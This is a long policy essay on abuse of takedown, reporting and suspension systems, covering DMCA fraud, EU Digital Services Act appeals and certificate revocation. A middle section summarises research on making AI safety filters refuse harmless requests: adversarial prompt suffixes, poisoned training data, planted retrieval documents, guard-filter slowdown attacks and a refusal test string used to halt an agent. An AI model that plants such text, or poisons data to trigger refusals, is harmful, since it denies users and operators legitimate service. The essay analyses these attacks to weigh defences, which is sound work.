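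The two men never appeared in court, so the judge ruled for Google by default on September 27, 2024, without a trial to test the evidence. The order in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, permanently bars them from sending Google false ownership claims or creating Google accounts. Google's complaint had demanded damages, but the company later asked only for the ban. In *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, TorrentFreak expected the order to have little effect on other scammers. The two men could also try again under false names, which they had allegedly used throughout.

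### Why the penalty rarely deters

Most victims can't afford to investigate 65 accounts and sue people abroad, as Google did, and an activist would first have to find out who was behind a fake persona. Loren (2011) noted that few people had brought misrepresentation claims since the DMCA took effect. A court first recommended money damages for a false notice in 2014, sixteen years after Congress passed the law, in a case brought by Automattic (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015, *Judge Awards WordPress Owner Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case*).

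The wording of the law makes such claims hard to win. The victim has to prove that the sender knew the copyright claim was false, so a careless firm with a bad AI tool may escape liability. The damage must also result from the service relying on the false claim and removing something, so the roughly 99% of Lumen's attempts that failed probably carried little risk of damages. For the same reason, Automattic would struggle to recover the cost of reviewing Enforcity's 838 notices.

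Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) describes the provision as having "no real teeth". The likely profits support that view. OCCRP found people charging up to $5,000 to use fake copyright claims to remove reporting from social media. Google's form includes a warning about a company that paid more than $100,000 after targeting lawful content. If someone charging $5,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $100,000, the expected penalty is $100, or 2% of the fee.

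Punishing honest mistakes more severely would catch more careless firms, but it could also discourage a photographer from filing a claim when they aren't sure whether a newspaper's use of a picture is legal. Checking ownership before removal would do more to reduce fraud. Alberto Fittarelli of the research group Citizen Lab says that review systems accept claims "based on superficial evidence" and leave the victims to disprove them (Citizen Lab, *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets*, 2026).

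### The cost of delay

Rights holders answer that most notices are valid and that every delay costs them money. Good evidence supports the claim about validity for large, regular senders. YouTube removed 98.6% of the videos reported through its form for approved companies in the second half of 2023, and recorded no abuse there. Link-Busters, the largest sender to Google Search, reported 3.2 billion addresses in 2025 and has a good record of accuracy, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Link-Busters mainly targets sites that offer pirated books.

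A film earns much of its money in its first weeks, so taking two weeks to check a copyright claim before removing a video could hurt a studio as badly as a two-week removal hurts an activist before an election. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that more than 200,000 people watched Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube without authorization around its release in May 2025. At $12 a ticket, Disney would have lost $2.4 million in sales if every viewer would otherwise have bought a ticket, which is unlikely.

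Pirates can also abuse counter-notices. The *Online Platform Anti-Piracy Report 2025* says they get removed links restored by filing one with Google, if the copyright holder takes no action within 10 business days. The copyright holder then has to sue or start the process again. Making counter-notices easier to use would also help these pirates.

Platforms could avoid much of this conflict by acting immediately on notices from senders with a long, accurate record and checking notices from unfamiliar senders first. An independent photographer without a record could provide the original file as evidence. For a disputed tweet or news report, the platform could ask for proof of the earlier publication date before removing anything.

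Platforms can usually delay closing an account even when they must remove a video right away. YouTube could have taken down Monitori's three videos and left the rest of the channel online until the outlet had time to respond. Platforms could also avoid counting several unverified claims from one sender as separate infringements, since all of them may rely on the same forged evidence.

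## Experiments that make AI safety filters block legitimate requests

An attacker can get a victim's legitimate requests to an AI service blocked by placing text that triggers the service's safety filter where the victim's AI model will read it. The text serves as false evidence, like the evidence that platforms often rely on when they accept false copyright claims, but the attacker doesn't have to file a complaint. In experiments, researchers have made filters block up to 99% of harmless requests this way, though the attacks were much weaker against larger commercial models.

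### What a safety filter checks

A safety filter checks an AI model's inputs and outputs and stops the exchange if it detects a violation. The filter may be a separate classifier, but developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and users often can't tell which of the two blocked their request.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built to prevent its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filter checks the user's prompt, then monitors the answer as the model writes it. A test that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more, so a false alarm in the first test uses some extra computing time but doesn't block anyone.

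In a trial on real traffic, this filter flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Some of those requests were presumably real violations, so it wrongly flagged at most 1 request in 2,000. Even that rate can matter for an agent, which may send 100 requests during one task. If flags were independent, the chance of at least one flag during such a task would be about 5% with the new filter and 32% with the old one.

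Anthropic's Fable models have broader filters, which cover offensive hacking, much of biology and some AI development work. Blocked requests usually go to a less capable model. According to an early Anthropic figure cited by Tech Jacks Solutions, this happened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%.

Averages also hide how often filters block people who work on sensitive subjects. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked AI models to screen 100 harmless biological sequences and 100 that stood in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 harmless sequences and 71 stand-ins, and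 the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. A refusal by Sonnet 5 therefore multiplies the odds that a sequence is dangerous by only about 1.5, compared with about 4 for Opus 4.8.

Programmers run into false positives too. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that encoded data can trigger the filters, including the identifiers that programmers' tools assign to saved changes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has made more progress in biology, where an update reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

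These errors are accidental, but the filters also check material from other people. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover files, web search results and content from connected services, so "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type".

### The 2024 experiments on filters

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tried to make filters block harmless questions, math problems and programming tasks. In their main experiment, the attacker added short text to the victim's prompt template, the standard wording that an app attaches to every request. An attacker might do this through a software flaw or by publishing a template for others to copy. The researchers used an automated search to find text that would trigger the filter but look like nonsense to a person.

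Attackers with a full copy of Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta has released publicly, made it block 98.8% of harmless requests by adding about 40 characters to the end of the prompt. When the added text appeared at a random place in the prompt, Llama Guard 3 blocked 83.5%, compared with 53.5% for the original Llama Guard. Attackers who could only send requests to Llama Guard 3 and observe the results still got about 85% of harmless requests blocked.

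The attack was much less effective against OpenAI's models. It made GPT-3.5 refuse 53% of requests and GPT-4o at most 16%, and text designed for Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7%. Llama Guard is a separate filter, whereas the GPT tests counted refusals by the model itself, so the low figures for GPT-4o don't show how well a separate filter in front of it would resist the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two defenses: making random changes to the prompt and adding protective wording. Both reduced the attack's success, but with either one the filter caught fewer than 30% of dangerous requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even when nobody was attacking it. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, at most about 0.3% of the requests such a filter blocks would be dangerous.

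In another experiment, the attacker tampered with the data used to train the model. After training on a few examples of refusals to harmless requests, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of such requests, or 78% when the prompt contained a trigger phrase the attacker had chosen. GPT-4o refused 2% without the phrase and 13% with it. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) examines a narrower attack, in which the attacker trains a model to refuse requests about one harmless topic or from one group of users, such as lawyers, and to answer all others normally. An operator would soon notice a model that refuses most requests, but one who checks only average performance could easily miss the narrower attack.

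Both attacks require considerable access. Someone who can change a victim's software or training data could often do worse than block requests.

### Documents that make a retrieval system refuse

Many AI services search a collection of documents before they answer a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection may include customer reviews, web pages or other material that strangers can write. An attacker can therefore block a particular answer by adding a document that the system will find and that causes the model to refuse.

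Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov suggest in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) that a business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. A refusal is also harder to challenge than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check.

The attacker could add and edit one document and send questions to the system, but didn't know which model it used. The system retrieved five documents per question, so the planted one usually appeared alongside four genuine ones. It still blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model and the document collection. In some of these cases, the model replied that it lacked information rather than refusing on safety grounds.

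The attack had practical limits. Each document targeted the exact wording of one question and took an average of 160 rounds of 32 trial versions to write, or roughly 5,000 queries, which a service could notice. Documents written for one model also worked poorly on others, with success rates of 0% to 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents written specifically for GPT-4o blocked one question out of ten.

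Shafran and colleagues also compared three small models and found that the one that scored best on a general safety benchmark was the easiest to stop from answering. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result makes sense because a model that refuses more readily gives an attacker more opportunities.

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They planted text about obviously forbidden subjects so that the model's safety training would make it refuse. They tested eight models on three document collections. Of the targeted questions GPT-4 could otherwise answer, it refused 79% in one collection and about 25% in the other two.

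One planted document could also block several questions. When the attacker knew how the search component worked, 785 planted documents in a collection of 5.2 million made GPT-3.5 refuse 3,889 of 4,232 questions, about five per document.

The two attacks responded very differently to the same defenses.

| Defense | Shafran and colleagues | Suo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the user's question | Success fell to between 2% and 16% | Success rose slightly, from 95% to 97% |
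| Retrieving more documents | Success fell, for example from 66% to 51% | Success rose |
| Detecting unnatural text | Worked well | Worked well |

Rewording probably defeated the first attack because the planted text was gibberish tuned to the exact wording of one question. The second attack relied on meaning, which rewording doesn't change. Rewording also did fairly little harm in the first experiment, where the system lost the ability to answer 5% to 14% of questions but gained answers to another 6% to 10%.

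Detecting unnatural text worked against both attacks, but according to both papers, attackers are likely to learn to write more naturally. Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to contaminated documents, so that a harmless question gets an answer even if one of the retrieved pages is about bombs. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces a benchmark that combines harmless and harmful questions with such documents, and proposes adjusting the model's internal activity toward the patterns in its own safe answers.

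Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates may not apply to current services.

### Filters that supervise agents

A filter that supervises an agent may check every action before the agent carries it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked filters that use a language model to reason about each action. They planted text that caused the filter to produce a very long analysis. The agent couldn't continue until the analysis finished, so the attack delayed it even if the filter didn't judge the action dangerous.

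Text developed on one openly available model made filters based on eight other models produce 13 to 63 times as much output as usual. In one test where several agents shared a filter, a planted document occupied it for more than 12 minutes. The other agents each waited about two minutes, although they had never read the document.

The operator can set a time limit but then has to decide what happens when the filter exceeds it. The researchers tested this with an agent that performed ten shopping tasks on a website containing hidden text.

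| Condition | Tasks completed | Times the filter exceeded its limit |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, allow the action after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, block the action after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With the blocking rule, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions. This is better evidence of harm than the drop in completed tasks from five to three, which could easily be due to chance. With the other rule, the agent submitted a payment before the filter had finished checking it.

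Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever rule the operator chooses for when the filter runs out of time. That is true if one rule covers every action, but an operator can set different rules for different actions. A timeout is no evidence that an action is dangerous, much as a missing email was no evidence against itch.io. After a timeout, the agent could continue reading a product page, where a mistake would do little harm, and ask its user before paying.

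The planted text also caused ordinary false positives. A coding agent rated none of its actions high-risk in the normal test, but gave harmless actions medium and high ratings after reading planted text in a project's files. Such text could affect every agent that later works on the project, until somebody removes it.

A common filter for malicious instructions failed to detect the text, which was fluent and resembled a real security document. The paper also argues that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully, but its results are mixed. In the shopping test, the attack slowed a filter based on GPT-4o mini 28-fold, but slowed one based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 7-fold.

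### A test string that stopped Claude

In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor stopped an AI agent that had been writing articles in breach of Wikipedia's rules on AI. The agent, TomWikiAssist, ran on Claude, and the editor posted a string of characters on its talk page that made Claude stop whenever it read them. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent stopped posting and that another editor then formally blocked its account. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* also describes the use of the string.

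Anthropic published the string in *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, so that they could trigger a refusal and test how their software handled it. The incident shows how a stranger can stop an agent without access to its account or computer, but it is not an example of a classifier mistaking harmless text for a violation.

Finding the cause took twelve hours, according to clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post written by the agent. The logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Its operator removed the Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing because the string was also in the agent's saved history. The operator eventually had to clear that history.

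A single planted string can cause a long outage. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that if an application sends the whole conversation to the model with each request, every later request fails until someone removes the string. Developers could avoid this by deleting the string from web pages before Claude reads them, or by resetting the conversation after a refusal, as Anthropic recommended.

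Website owners also used the string. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger aphyr described putting it in web pages to keep Claude from reading them. Owners may have good reason to keep AI systems out, but the string ended the user's entire conversation, even though blocking the page would have been enough. The security researcher Olejnik pointed out that the string could also stop an automated review of a submitted document before any checks had run.

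Anthropic had disabled the string's effect by May 2026, according to Frichette, but its actual filters still scan third-party content. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology filter stops. The victim pays even if someone else planted the text that triggered the block. After a block, the Claude apps continue the conversation on a weaker model by default, but developers who connect their own software to Claude have to set up that switch themselves. Otherwise the request ends, and an agent may stop halfway through its work.

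### From blocked requests to suspended accounts

The experiments measured blocked or delayed requests but did not test whether repeated triggers would get the victim's account suspended, which depends on rules that AI providers rarely publish. Anthropic lists repeated usage policy violations as a reason for banning accounts, but its help page on blocked Fable requests doesn't mention suspension. TomWikiAssist's logs recorded the planted string as policy violations, but there is no report that Anthropic suspended its operator's account.

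Counting every flag as a violation would be risky even without an attacker. Suppose a provider suspended any account that received five flags in a month, and a developer's agents sent 6,000 harmless requests in that time. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the developer would receive three flags on average and have about an 18% chance of reaching five. A planted file that triggered the filter every time an agent read it could produce five flags within minutes.

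As with connected abuse reports, a provider could count all the flags caused by one file as a single flag. It could also record whether the flagged text came from the user or from a page the agent had opened. Finding the text on a web page wouldn't prove the user innocent, because the user could have published harmful instructions there and sent the agent to read them. But the provider could block the dangerous exchange immediately and find out who wrote the text before deciding whether to suspend the account.

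## Appeals and penalties for false reports in European law

In the European Union, a platform that suspends an account must give its owner an explanation and a chance to appeal. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, also lets the owner take the dispute to an independent body, and requires platforms to stop processing reports from people who keep filing baseless ones. These rights have been hard to use. By March 2026, platforms had sent Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, the evidence in fewer than 3% of the suspension disputes it was ready to review. Platforms also don't have to follow its decisions.

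### One suspended account

In May 2026, Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had blocked the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of a project that rents equipment to queer and trans artists. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta blocked them because they were linked to his Facebook account, which it had already taken down. He said Meta's email gave no specific reason. The link to appeal led to a page stating that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

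Only his side is public, so Meta may have had a reason he doesn't know about. If the suspension was a mistake, the DSA should have helped him in several ways.

Article 17 required Meta to give him "clear and specific" reasons by the time the block took effect. Meta should have told him which facts it relied on, which rule he had supposedly broken, and whether software had found the violation or made the decision. If someone had sent Meta a formal notice of illegal content, Meta should have told him that too. An email without a specific reason seems to fall well short of these requirements, though Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as the DSA requires.

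Article 20 gave him six months to complain to Meta free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not make it by automated means alone. The article doesn't specify how long a person must spend on a case or what they must examine, so a platform might comply even if an employee approves the software's recommendation within seconds. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals and got no answer.

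Under Article 21, he could choose a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a complex case. Unlike someone who files a US copyright counter-notice, he wouldn't have to consent to a lawsuit. If the body agreed with him, Meta would pay the fee but could still leave the accounts closed. He could also go to court.

Article 23 would matter only if false reports had caused the suspension, which nobody has suggested here. Meta would then have to warn anyone who frequently filed such reports and, if they continued, temporarily stop processing their reports. That might protect later targets, but it wouldn't restore his accounts.

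### Why the penalty misses most mass reporting

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the rule's wording, which applies the penalty to people who "frequently" submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints. If 1,000 people each report an activist once, none of them has done so frequently. The penalty does apply to one person who files such reports through 40 accounts, provided the platform can link the accounts.

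"Manifestly" also sets a high bar. Under the DSA's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any real analysis. The notices in the Tanzanian copyright campaign would clearly not have met that standard, because the tweets perfectly matched the backdated websites.

The third gap, which may be the largest, is that Article 23 covers only formal notices of illegal content and complaints against a platform's decisions. A user who clicks "Report" because a profile looks fake is usually invoking the platform's own rules instead. Platforms can punish false reports of that kind, but the article doesn't require them to.

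A narrow rule makes sense because frequent reporters can be victims of frequent abuse. The prior warning and case-by-case assessment protect them from losing their only way to get help.

Platforms must publish how many people they suspend for submitting manifestly unfounded notices or complaints. This figure counts penalties rather than false reports, so a platform could report zero either because its users are honest or because it never enforces the rule.

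### Which services the rules cover

The duties depend on what a service does with its users' material. A hosting service stores it, and an online platform also makes it available to the public. Platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from most of the duties.

| Service | Reasons | Internal complaint | Outside dispute body | Penalty for false notices |
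|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network or marketplace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small platform | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cloud provider or web host | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI chatbot | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Registrar or registry | No | No | No | No |

The DSA's preamble groups registrars with services that merely pass information along. Registrars must still explain their restrictions in their terms and apply them proportionately. A European marketplace in itch.io's position therefore couldn't demand a statement of reasons from its registrar, but it could argue that switching off a whole domain over one page was disproportionate. A European company in Railway's position could demand reasons from Google Cloud if the suspension concerned material on its account, but it would have no right to an outside review.

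AI services are harder to classify under the law because the EU adopted it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. A chatbot company seems to be a hosting service because it stores its users' conversations, but it may not be an online platform because it doesn't usually publish them. If that reading is right, a banned customer can ask for reasons, but the company can decide whether to offer an appeal. A letter like the one Anthropic sent to a user in Georgia, which mentioned "signals" of violations without describing them, would probably not be specific enough for a customer in the EU.

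Articles 17, 20 and 21 cover suspensions imposed because information the user provided was illegal or broke the service's terms. Meta said it had suspended No Kings mainly for reading too fast, and Anthropic bans people for connecting from unsupported countries. It is doubtful that a European user could invoke these articles in either situation. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that Hungary's dispute body has already turned away people whose accounts were suspended after a hack, because it saw no decision that they could challenge under Article 21.

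Article 17 also makes an exception for spam, meaning deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. If software mistakes someone for a spammer, they will therefore probably get no explanation, although they need one as much as anyone else.

### What the dispute bodies' figures measure

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. The body had received just over 24,000 in the year to March 2026. In that year, 44% of the eligible disputes came from people who wanted an account back. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, recorded 8,749 cases in its 2025 report. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, summarize its results. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, publishes the outcomes of users' appeals to the company itself.

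| Source and period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025 to September 2026 | 74% | Share of platform decisions it overturned after seeing the content |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 72% | Share of its decisions made by default, without seeing the content |
| User Rights, 2025 | 84.4% | Share of concluded cases in which it found the platform's decision unjustified |
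| User Rights, 2025 | 72.1% | The same share, counting only cases with a substantive legal review |
| Tumblr, July to December 2025 | 42% | Share of user appeals that Tumblr granted, or 47% without duplicates |

Appeals Centre Europe's 74% overturn rate reveals very little about wrongful suspensions, because more than 70% of the decisions it made after seeing the content in the year to March 2026 concerned posts that a platform had left up. Overturning those decisions meant telling the platform to remove the posts. The rate has risen from 59%, and scams may account for part of the increase. According to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* (2026), platforms had left up more than 1,000 reported scam posts, 86% of which broke the rules.

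The overturn rate for suspensions was 35%, but platforms choose when to send evidence. Meta sent it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. If Meta mostly sent evidence in cases it expected to win, the share of wrongful bans among the rest would be higher. It may instead have sent whatever was easy to find.

When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide in the user's favour by default. Nobody has looked at the post in these cases, so the 7,378 default decisions are evidence of poor cooperation by platforms, not of 7,378 mistakes. The Centre asks for the last post that led to the ban, and platforms sometimes reply that they can't locate it or send only the text of the user's profile. Unless the platform has since deleted the post, it is hard to see how it could have considered an appeal properly without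 being able to find it.

The Centre has since seen some improvement from Meta on suspensions, but Google supplied only two of the more than 850 pieces of content the Centre requested in the year to September 2026. MyJoyOnline had reported in May that YouTube said it was committed to working with dispute bodies and had agreed to share disputed content.

User Rights has the same problem. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% of cases on the basis that information was missing, nearly always for the user. That probably explains why it decides for users more often overall than after a substantive review.

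Some users can't get even a default decision. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe didn't accept cases about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, which excluded many victims of Meta's 2025 bans. It seems to have widened its scope since, because child exploitation and abuse came up in 29% of its latest eligible disputes from Ireland. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, accepts disputes over suspensions that platforms attribute to illegal content.

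### Platforms' own error rates

TikTok's published precision implies that its automated moderation has an error rate of 2.4%, which seems impossible to reconcile with dispute bodies overturning most of the decisions they review.

A platform could have a low error rate and still see most disputed decisions overturned if wrongly treated users are much more likely to seek a review. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 2.4% of them wrong. If one in 100 of the wrongly treated users goes to a dispute body, it will receive 240 valid complaints. If only one in 11,600 of the other users does, it will receive 84 invalid ones, and it will overturn 74% of the decisions it reviews.

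TikTok's 2.4% covers all its automated actions, so it can't be used as the error rate for account suspensions.

### Meta's commitments of November 2026

In October 2025, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge its decisions. Meta offered changes, and the Commission made them legally binding on November 30, 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

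People who appeal will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files. Until now, users couldn't submit a document to show, for example, that a Facebook page belonged to them. The father in San Francisco needed to show Google a police report, and the gym owner in Santa Barbara would have had much to explain about his business.

Martha Dimitratou, who founded Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will check submitted evidence and how much of that work it will automate. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that she also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The published commitments set no such deadlines. Dimitratou's group has documented more than 360 cases in EU countries this year, and account holders told it that their efforts under the DSA had mostly failed.

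Reporting illegal content to Meta will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Users will pick a category such as fraud and won't have to give a legal explanation. This should help victims a lot, but it will also save time for anyone who organizes false reports. A category also gives reviewers less to check than an explanation does. Meta will automatically fill in the names of logged-in users, which at least makes it easier to count people who repeatedly file false reports.

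The Commission told Ströbele Romero that accepting the commitments doesn't mean it has found Meta's reporting system fully compliant. It has no other open case about Meta's moderation or complaint procedures, though it can start one.

### Court rulings on automated restrictions

The most detailed rulings concern a tweet from October 2023, in which Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy activist, linked to a news article that contained the term "child porn". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X's software flagged the tweet under the company's child abuse policy and made his account harder to find. X didn't tell him, and he learned of it from other people.

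Mekić sued under the DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Amsterdam's district court ruled for him twice in 2024. The court found that X had broken Article 17 of the DSA and had failed to give users an effective way to contact the company, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. In the GDPR case, the court ordered X to hand over his data or pay €4,000 a day.

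X had given him only about 10% of the data and said the rest might contain company secrets. On April 14, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also ruled that he should have full access, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that companies cannot automatically refuse such requests by citing trade secrets.

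Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions where a contract requires them, but the person must be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. An appeal court applied this rule to a politician whose posts Meta had quietly shown to fewer people. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the restriction did not meet the requirements because no human had been involved and he had no way to challenge it. The court treated the loss of reach as serious because he needed to spread his message as a politician. Someone who lost a hobby account might find a serious effect harder to prove.

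Article 22 of the GDPR could fill some of the DSA's gaps because it isn't limited to platforms. If an AI company or a registrar bans someone by software alone, that person could invoke it, even if the ban had nothing to do with content. But it protects only individuals, so a company like Railway couldn't use it.

Courts can also order a platform to restore an account, which dispute bodies can only recommend. In March 2025, a Greek court told Meta to reactivate a user's Facebook and Instagram accounts. She had argued that Meta gave no clear reason and rejected her standard objection without explanation, according to Proto Thema's *Greek court orders Meta to reactivate user's Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2025).

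### Non-binding decisions, delay and cost

Whether a user benefits from winning at a dispute body depends heavily on the platform. User Rights, one such body, found that TikTok handled the content as the body had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

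Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that European lawmakers chose non-binding decisions because they feared a binding system would turn private bodies into courts. That fear is reasonable, and Eder and colleagues add that a well-argued decision can still encourage a user to sue. But few people will sue over an Instagram account, and the low figures for Meta suggest that goodwill isn't enough. Platforms could at least be required to explain in writing why they refuse to follow a decision, so that regulators can examine their reasons.

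Delay is a problem even when the platform cooperates. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026 and says it has since cut that by about two weeks. This is much faster than the two and a half years Mekić spent in court, but the account normally stays closed in the meantime, which could ruin a small business.

The quickest remedy is for the platform to reconsider as soon as the dispute arrives. That settled 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, though the share ranged from around 2% at one platform to more than half at another. The EU could also require platforms to restore an account temporarily if they miss the 30-day deadline for evidence. Scammers would try to exploit this rule, so it would need exceptions for fraud and threats to someone's safety. A platform could avoid having to restore the account by sending the post before the deadline.

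Platforms complain most about the cost. The eleven certified bodies are free for users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose. Sullivan and colleagues, who run a working group for platforms, argue that this rewards bodies for taking as many cases as possible. The idea for Article 21 came partly from a laboratory game in which outside review made moderation more accurate. In that game, decisions were binding and complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won. Under the final law, decisions are not binding and such fees are optional, so the experiment is weak evidence for the current system.

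Competition then pushed the fees to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 charge but never collected it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible. About half of those fell outside Article 21, and explaining the rules more clearly might have prevented many of them more fairly than a fee. A small refundable fee would still be worth testing. Platforms can also lower their bills by making fewer mistakes or correcting them early.

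The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026, identifies five problem areas, including fees, the exchange of evidence and the implementation of decisions. It recommends closer cooperation and shared practices. The Commission had invited the large platforms to a workshop on Article 21 in October, and says it will use the study's results when supervising them.

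### Whether explanations help abusers

Platforms reasonably argue that detailed reasons help abusers adapt. If Instagram told the operator of a data-copying bot that the limit was 40 pages a minute, the operator would soon slow the bot to just below that rate.

Most wrongly suspended people don't need that much detail. Soza Martínez needed to know which post or action Meta objected to and which rule it had supposedly broken. A platform can usually tell a user this without revealing its thresholds or the other signals it combines. There will be exceptions, such as a fraud ring that would learn from one message which of its accounts the platform had connected.

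Secrecy also does less to stop professional abusers than it seems to. Someone with 500 disposable accounts can find a speed limit by running each at a different speed and seeing which ones get suspended. An honest user has one account and can't experiment with it, so they depend much more on being told what went wrong.

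## Revoking an AI agent's credentials: the certificate precedent and current proposals

An appeal over a suspended account can take months. By contrast, a company that issues web certificates, which browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site, must sometimes revoke one within 24 hours. Several proposals would halt AI agents in a similar way, by declaring their credentials invalid so that other systems refuse them. Certificates are the closest precedent, and in 2017 a researcher got one revoked using false evidence.

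### The 24-hour deadline

A web certificate ties a domain name to a public key. The site's owner holds the matching private key and uses it to prove that the site is genuine. If someone else gets the private key, they can impersonate the site, so the certificate authority that issued the certificate has to revoke it.

CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which certificate authorities and browser makers write together, give an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that the certificate's private key was compromised. The deadline is the same if the certificate's owner asks for revocation or the authority can't rely on its original check of who controlled the domain. For most other problems, such as misuse of the certificate, the limit is five days. CA/Browser Forum (2018) defined a compromised key as one that an unauthorized person has learned or had access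 to, so a reporter doesn't have to show that anyone used it to do harm.

Anybody can report a problem with a certificate. Within 24 hours, the certificate authority must investigate and send preliminary findings to both the reporter and the certificate's owner. This gives the owner a chance to respond, which many of the people Meta banned did not have. When the authority chooses a revocation date within the time limit, it is supposed to consider the harm revocation would cause, the number of reports and who sent them.

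Revocation is permanent. The rules forbid authorities from listing a certificate as suspended, and a revoked certificate must stay on the list until after its expiry date. If the authority revoked a certificate by mistake, the owner needs a new one.

Revocation can also take effect later than the deadline suggests. Software may store an answer about a certificate's status and reuse it until it expires, according to *Revocation method is missing by subCA* (Han and Gable, 2026), a mailing list discussion. The rules let such answers last up to ten days, so some software may keep trusting a stolen key for days after the authority has revoked the certificate.

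### A revocation based on a forged key

*How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (Böck, 2017) describes a test of how carefully certificate authorities check reports that a private key has leaked. The security researcher Hanno Böck registered two domains under a hidden identity and got test certificates for them from Symantec and Comodo, the biggest authorities at the time. He then reported both private keys as compromised, using forged keys as evidence.

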